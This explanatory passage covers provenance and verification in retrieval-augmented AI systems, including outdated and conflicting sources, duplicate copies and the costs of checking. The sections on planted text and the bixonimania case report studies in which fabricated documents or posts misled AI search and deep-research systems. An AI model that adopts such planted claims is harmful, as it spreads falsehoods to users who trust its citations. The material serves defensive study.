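Influence also matters when some material should not affect the answer. For example, a company may forbid a hiring system to consider medical records. Faizan and Alharthi raise the possibility that an attacker could plant a document that steers the answer without being cited. A support check covers only cited passages, so the operator has to remove or edit the uncited ones to find out whether they changed the answer.

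## Sound links to false, outdated or conflicting sources

An answer can pass every check described so far and still be wrong, because none of them tests whether the sources are accurate. The checks establish only that each label leads to a real entry, each snippet matches its source, the passages support the claims, and the model drew the claims from those passages.

Citing sources more often doesn't seem to prevent wrong answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.31 between how often six chatbots cited sources and how often they were right. This was not statistically significant, although a comparison of only six chatbots could miss a real relationship.

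### A source that was never right

Suppose the company's managers agreed to keep inspection logs for six years, but someone typed "five" when publishing version 3 of the pump rules. The stored text has the right hash, the snippet matches its offsets, and the sentence supports an answer of "five years".

An auditor cannot detect this mistake from the entry, because every field describes the published text. The auditor would also need a link to the decision behind the rule, such as the minutes of the managers' meeting. For outside sources, the most useful addition is a record of corrections and retractions. The program should check for new ones each time it uses the source, since a publisher may retract a paper years after the operator saved it.

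### A source that used to be right

An authentic source can also go out of date. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the example of a booking confirmation. After someone cancels the booking, the confirmation is still authentic and an auditor can still trace it, but there is no longer a room. TRACE is software that decides which stored notes an AI agent may still use when it returns to a shared project. It distinguishes three relations:

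- **Provenance:** where a statement came from, here the booking confirmation.
- **Support:** which of the task's needs the statement serves, here a place to stay. This is looser than support in the sense used so far.
- **Invalidation:** a later event that changes whether the statement still applies, here the cancellation.

The cancellation adds an invalidation link and leaves the provenance link as it was, so no check of provenance can detect it.

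For documents, a validity period and a replacement link do the same job. Suppose version 4 of the pump rules takes effect on 1 July 2026 and changes five years to ten. The entry for the old sentence then gets an end date and a link to the new sentence. It applies to a question about time t if

start ≤ t < end

The operator should keep version 3 because it is still the right source for a question about May 2026. Wikidata, a public database, already records start and end dates for many facts, and *FRESCO* (2026) uses these dates to test whether ranking software can pick the passage that is both relevant and current.

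#### How models handle outdated documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. When given one genuine but outdated piece of evidence per question, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer on 30% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents, and a Qwen model did so on 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

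GPT-5.5 did badly too, changing 74 of 83 correct medical answers, but in *RAG-Stress*, GPT-5.6 usually did not adopt the planted answer. The tests differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that outdated medical advice was once correct, so the model has probably read many texts that agree with it.

For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old evidence unchanged and moved the date of the question from before the change to after it. The four models they tested adjusted their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47, or in all 50 when a small table gave the same information. Smaller models improved less. An evidence package should therefore state the end date rather than rely on the model to infer it from a publication date.

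Recording the wrong kind of date can do harm. The pump entry records that the operator captured version 3 on 2 March 2026, but not when the rule applied. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a date when the newer one was current. In one example, the older version listed an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins. They labelled one version as collected on the date in the question and the other as collected a day later, then swapped the labels.

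All five open-weight models were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the matching date. Instructions to ignore collection dates had little effect. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the difference was at most 2.3 points on a smaller set of pages.

The operator can have a program, rather than the model, choose the version that was current on the date in question. For questions about the earlier date, this raised the five models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points compared with showing them both versions. But Oh and colleagues warn that choosing by date can discard later corrections. If version 4 only fixes the typing error in version 3, the program would still choose version 3 for a question about May 2026. The replacement link should therefore record whether the new version changes the rule or corrects a mistake.

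#### When nobody records the replacement

Some changes invalidate a statement without anyone mentioning it. In another of TRACE's examples, a travel plan includes a pickup from the Sunrise Hotel. The team later books a different hotel, and nobody says the pickup is now wrong. TRACE first has a model list later events that might affect an older note, then applies a stricter check to determine whether each one does.

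On 200 test cases of this kind, TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, while the best of the five other methods in the main comparison scored 30.0%. Without the search for unstated changes, TRACE's score fell by about 26 points. On a smaller subset, a method that updates the stored notes as new information arrives scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9%, but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE had no consistent advantage on another benchmark where the replacements were explicit, so ordinary replacement links may be enough when someone keeps them up to date.

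### Two sources that disagree

Suppose the collection also contains the pump manual, in which the manufacturer tells owners to keep inspection logs for eight years. If the model answers "five years" and cites only the company's rules, citation recall and precision are still both 1.

A list of contrary passages would show the reader that the sources conflict. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues treat contradiction as a separate relation from support and invalidation. Many entailment models can also detect contradictions, so a program can build the list by testing each claim against everything the retriever found, including segments that the packer dropped. Someone still has to review the results, because the list would probably include the seven-year exception, which limits the five-year rule but doesn't contradict it. The list also can't include passages from documents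 that the retriever missed.

Without such a list, the model's choice between the sources may depend on its own preferences. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or other entity. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media accounts. That order is a sensible default, but it would lead a model to the wrong answer when a newspaper is correct and the government source is not.

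The researchers also tested the models with no sources named, which left no basis for a choice, and added the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10% on average, and only one gave it more than 50%. These older models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current systems may do better.

### Several copies of one original

Copies of a report can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false, and the claim starts with even odds. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three independent reports raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 75%.

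Schuster and colleagues tested repetition by putting a government table against two identical tables from social media:

| How the social media claim appeared | What the models preferred |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two accounts | The social media claim |
| Twice, from the same account | The social media claim |
| Once, with both accounts named | The government claim |

All 13 models followed this pattern. The second row is the most worrying, because repeating the same table from the same account adds no evidence. The third row suggests that a packer should show repeated text once and list its sources beside it. This has a drawback when the sources are independent, because the models then gave the second source little weight.

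The package also needs an origin field that groups entries derived from the same original, so that a program can count origins instead of entries. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) studies a similar design that groups records by source before the model answers. Telling the model to count each source once is less dependable. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested that instruction in 2,976 artificial scenarios and found that following it did not always coincide with a better result.

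Filling in the origin field can be hard. Matching hashes reveal exact copies and word overlap reveals close ones, but a paraphrase may leave no sign of where it came from. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that in early 2024 a Swedish team invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The researcher behind the test says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she used several outlets to make the disease seem credible to AI systems. Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all treated it as real. A package with all four texts would have four valid identifiers for sources that share a single origin.

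### Text planted to mislead

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts about an invented concept on public websites, and eight of ten AI search services cited them within a week. They also examined 22 publishing sites connected to domains that these services often cite, and found that 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. People with worse motives can do the same. A web address identifies the site that hosts a page, but not necessarily who wrote the page or whether anyone reviewed it before publication, so the evidence entry needs to record both.

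Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how false sources affect systems that search repeatedly and write long reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source systems, each run with three models, without putting anything on the public web. They counted a report as misled only if it presented the false conclusion as its own.

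No report did so without the planted documents. With one planted document, 54.7% of reports did, and with three, 61.0% did. Further documents made no consistent difference, so counting sources would have offered little protection.

The rate varied with the apparent publisher. With three documents, it was 61.0% when they seemed to come from highly authoritative institutions and 46.2% when they seemed to come from institutions with little authority. For Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, the figures were 54% and 8%. All of these documents were fabricated, so a publisher field is useful only if the program independently checks the publisher before filling it in, for example through a signature. If the program copies the name from the document, the field may make a false source more convincing.

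The researchers included a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading when they examined it separately. Three of these models also ran the report-writing systems, so the same model could reject a document when asked about it and later rely on it in a report. This suggests checking each source separately before it enters the package.

Later checks helped less reliably. On one of the systems, Zhu and colleagues added both an instruction to verify evidence and a second agent to review the finished report. The rate fell from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same collection, including the planted documents, and may have accepted them as confirmation.

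### Finding and correcting the error

When a source is wrong, links to it make the resulting errors easier to find and correct. If the company discovers the typing error in version 3, the operator can search the stored packages for pump-rules/v3/s1, list every answer that cited the sentence, and send corrections to the employees who received those answers. Without the links, someone would have to search the answers for "five years", which would return answers about other rules and miss any that said "60 months".

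This advantage begins only when someone notices the mistake, and citations may delay that, since they raise trust and few people open them.

Tracing an error also doesn't repair it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI systems with lasting memory, treats a record's origin and the ability to undo its effects, called rollback, as separate properties. It describes rollback as the rarest capability. An operator therefore needs an index from each source to the answers, summaries and notes that used it, and a procedure for correcting them.

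The index also has to cover copies. The preprint server later removed both papers on bixonimania. A search for their identifiers would find the answers that cited them but would miss those that cited the blog posts, unless the entries shared an origin field.

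## What provenance costs in tokens, time and storage

An operator needs resources to keep the links between an answer and its sources, and further resources to check them. To keep a link, the operator creates an identifier, puts a label in the prompt and stores the record. This adds little overhead if the prompt holds only short labels. Checking can take almost no resources or many times as much as producing the answer, depending on what the auditor wants to know.

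### Short labels in the prompt, full records outside it

Many databases identify records by a UUID, a standard code of 36 characters. Hale, in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, counted 24 tokens for one UUID with OpenAI's tokenizer. Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026), a company engineering blog post, gives about 10, which may be a rough estimate or come from another tokenizer.

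Suppose a package has 20 entries, each with a 15-token snippet, and a full record needs 24 tokens for a UUID, 45 for a SHA-256 hash and 11 for the version and offsets.

| Part of the package | Tokens per entry | Tokens for 20 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet | 15 | 300 |
| Short label, such as E2 | 3 | 60 |
| Full record | 80 | 1,600 |

The package takes 360 tokens with short labels and 1,900 with full records. The answering model doesn't need the hashes, which would displace evidence under a fixed token budget. A table outside the prompt can map a label such as E2 to its full record without using any tokens. Short labels also make the answer shorter, since the model would otherwise write out a UUID for every citation. Dexter found that models sometimes get UUIDs wrong by swapping two characters or confusing two records.

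In the CoEM memory system, the prompt identifies each excerpt by three numbers (the chunk, the start and the end), and a manifest outside the prompt maps them to positions in the original document. Li and colleagues count identifiers and separators towards the memory's 1,024 tokens, so longer identifiers would leave less room for facts.

### Tokens for answering and for checking

Mody counted the tokens that the answering model and the checker read for each ASQA question. The table gives the averages at the one-quarter budget.

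| Method | Answering model's input | Checking against declared sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 798 | 371 | 1,169 |
| Reranking | 210 | 171 | 381 |
| Sentence selection | 277 | 112 | 389 |
| Merging duplicates | 277 | 118 | 395 |
| Summarising | 127 | 0 | 127 |
| Token pruning | 253 | 0 | 253 |

Sentence selection used a third as many tokens as the full text but lowered answer quality somewhat. Checking also took less work because the cited entries were shorter.

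The summariser's figure is zero because it had declared no sources. The program therefore rejected every claim without running the entailment model, and no source evidence reached the checker. Checking the same answers against the summaries took 84 tokens.

To check compressed text against the original sources, the program first has to find those sources, and the table doesn't count the tokens this takes. Mody's recovery procedure runs up to ten entailment tests for each piece of compressed text. If a sentence and a piece take 30 tokens each, ten tests use 600 tokens. The summariser uses only 262 fewer tokens than sentence selection, so recovering the links for a single piece could use more tokens than the summariser saves.

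The table also leaves out the tokens in the written answer and those the compressor processes. On QASPER, the summariser cut the answering model's input to 125 tokens for papers that averaged 4,672, but it first had to read the text it shortened. The sum of the two columns is also only a rough guide to price, because a token read by a small entailment model costs much less than one read by a large answering model.

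### Fast and slow checkers

Exact checks need no model. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a checker for explanations of credit-card recommendations. It looks up each identifier, name and number that the model declares in lists of permitted values, which takes an ordinary processor very little time. The main burden is false alarms. Gupta's checker, for example, treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports an exact search for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.12% matched. Some of the roughly 536,000 failures occurred only because the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash. Fixing the text format first takes much less time than having people review the failures.

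Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a model or a person. Li and colleagues compared several checkers on the same 2,000 proposed facts, using one data-centre GPU and checking one source-fact pair at a time. "Faithfulness" here means the share of accepted facts that the source supports.

| Checker | Time per pair | Faithfulness | Unsupported facts accepted | Supported facts rejected |
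|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 64.0% | 100% | 0% |
| The 4B memory model checking itself | 165 ms | 89.8% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| Small entailment model | 4.2 ms | 94.9% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Small entailment model, calibrated | 4.3 ms | 97.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| 9B language model | 295 ms | 97.5% | 4.3% | 5.8% |

The calibrated small model was almost as accurate as the 9-billion-parameter model and about 69 times as fast. At these speeds, a million pairs would take 72 minutes with the small model and 82 hours with the large one. Calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to fit human labels, added almost no running time. But two annotators had to label 3,000 pairs to calibrate the model, choose the threshold and test the result. The pairs were also short, since the checker rejected any longer than 512 tokens.

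In CoEM, the small checker probably adds very little to the total time. During training, the model proposed about 2.55 facts per chunk. At that rate, reading 6,400 documents in 128 chunks would require about 326 checks, which would take 1.4 seconds with the small checker and 96 seconds with the large one. The whole process took 548 seconds per question.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared prices on 495 human-labeled claims. Jev is a commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims.

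| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Jev, with uncertain claims sent to GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

GPT-6 Astra and Jev have similar accuracy but make different errors. GPT-6 Astra passed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, and Jev passed 46. Judging by the totals, GPT-6 Astra also rejected 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev did. At these error rates, an operator checking 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, would pay about $9 more for GPT-6 Astra than for Jev, catch four or five more unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 80 more supported ones. If people review every flagged claim, their time will cost far more than the model.

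The combined method saves money, but it passes more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra alone. Jev's probabilities may not have helped choose which claims to send on, because sending the same share at random cost $2.81 and worked about as well.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which compares tools for checking references, also reports that checking with a language model cost about a hundred times as much as using rule-based tools. Letting the model run searches multiplied that cost by two to five.

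### How stored links save time

Recording links from claims to source entries in advance makes checking faster because the checker doesn't have to search the whole source. The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has no such links, so a small entailment model compares each claim with up to 31 chunks of the source. Ten claims can therefore take 310 comparisons, whereas ten comparisons would be enough if each claim had a stored link to one entry.

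Finding a source on the open web takes much longer. *CiteCheck* (2026) reports an average of 8.72 seconds to find candidate sources for one academic citation, before any checking. That is about 2,000 times as long as CoEM's small model takes to check a pair. In tests of *RefVerifier* (2026), which checks references in scientific manuscripts, fetching the sources took between 35% and 91% of the running time. Much of this delay came from limits on outside services and from downloading PDFs, so an operator who already stores the sources would avoid it.

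### What removal tests cost

Tests of influence take a lot of compute because the answering model has to run again. Ten passages require 11 runs, one with all of them and one with each passage missing. At that rate, ProvenAI's main evaluation would have needed 81,455 runs, so Faizan and Alharthi left the test out.

Looking for passages that duplicate or depend on each other takes more runs. Removing each pair in turn from a package of ten passages adds 45 runs, and trying every combination takes 1,024 in total, compared with eight for a package of three. An operator can reduce the number of runs by removing only the cited passages, but this will miss uncited passages that shaped the answer.

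Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effects of all the removals together. Their method reduces the attention that the model gives to each part of the prompt by an adjustable amount. It then calculates how the output responds to random combinations of these reductions. The number of model evaluations grows in proportion to

min( n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε )

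where n is the number of parts and ε is the acceptable error. Beyond a certain point, a longer prompt needs no more evaluations. The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which roughly means that complicated interactions between many parts have little effect.

Ignoring constant factors, the second expression is about 15 for ε = 0.1 and 215 for ε = 0.01. For ten passages, removing each one in turn is therefore simpler and probably takes less computation. The method becomes useful when an auditor wants to test thousands of tokens individually. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, and Liaw and colleagues tested it only on a model with 1 billion parameters.

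### Old versions, deletion and access

Keeping the old source versions that the exact checks depend on takes little storage. A 100-kilobyte document with a new version every month for seven years has 84 versions, which take 8.4 megabytes. 100,000 such documents would take 840 gigabytes before compression. If the program stores each distinct text once, under its hash, unchanged captures take almost no extra space.

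Logs of AI agents can grow quickly because each request usually repeats the conversation so far. Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, found that a general-purpose compression program shrank their own records 20-fold, while their database's built-in compression shrank them less than 2-fold. Storing only the newest message in each request would have missed changes in the 80% of sessions that also altered earlier parts of the conversation. A program that writes evidence packages can store each snippet once and, for each answer, keep only an ordered list of entries and the version of the prompt template.

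An operator should keep each source version for as long as any stored answer cites it. If a company keeps answers for three years but old source versions for only one, auditors will find citations they can't follow.

Sometimes the operator has to delete a source earlier. European Union law, for example, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as a legal duty to keep it. Suppose an answer quotes an inspection log that names an employee. Erasing the log leaves copies of the quotation in the package, the answer, the checker's records and the backups. The index that links sources to answers, which the operator needs for corrections, can also help find these copies.

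Deleting an event from an append-only log breaks its chain of hashes, so the program can keep the text outside the log and record only a hash of the text combined with a long random number. The operator can then erase the text and the random number without breaking the chain, but nobody can afterwards check the claims that depended on that text. Without the random number, anyone could recover a short text such as "Anna Berg earns 52,000 euros" by trying every plausible salary until the hash matched. The operator should also record when and why the text was erased, so that an auditor doesn't mistake the gap for tampering.

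A copied snippet can also bypass the permissions on its source. If a manager asks about a confidential disciplinary file, the stored package will contain sentences from it, and anyone who can read the audit records can read those sentences. The program should check permissions when it retrieves a segment and again whenever someone opens the package, since that person may have lost access. Omission records need the same protection, because a dropped segment's identifier, such as plant-closure-2027/v1/s4, can reveal a secret even without the text.

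An operator can avoid storing a copy of the snippet by keeping only its offsets and a protected hash, as with copyrighted sources. It can also check claims against snippets with a small entailment model on its own computers, which avoids sharing the text with an outside company.

### Checking every answer lightly and a sample thoroughly

An operator can run the quick checks on every answer and the slow ones only on a sample. Suppose a system writes 100,000 answers a month, each with ten passages in its package and five claims that cite one entry each. The table uses CoEM's timing for the small model and assumes that a person needs two minutes to check an answer.

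| Check | Answers covered | Extra work per month |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, hashes, offsets and snippets | All | Little processor time |
| Small entailment model | All | 36 minutes on one GPU |
| Human review | 500 | 17 hours |
| Removal tests | 1,000 | 10,000 model runs |

Removal tests take ten extra runs per answer, so testing every answer would take a million extra runs. Testing 1% of the answers would add 10% to the normal number of runs.

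A random sample shows how common a problem is. If 50 of the 1,000 tested answers don't depend on their cited evidence, the rate for the whole month is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The sample can't show which of the other 99,000 answers have the problem, so high-stakes answers, such as those about a patient's medicine, should always get the thorough checks.

The sample for human review should include answers that passed the automatic checks. If reviewers see only answers that failed, they will find false alarms but not the errors the entailment model missed. The operator should also take a new sample after changing the model, the prompt or the packer, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

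Human reviewers can check stored packages months later, but removal tests need the model that wrote the answer. Providers withdraw old models, so the operator should run these tests soon after the answers are written.
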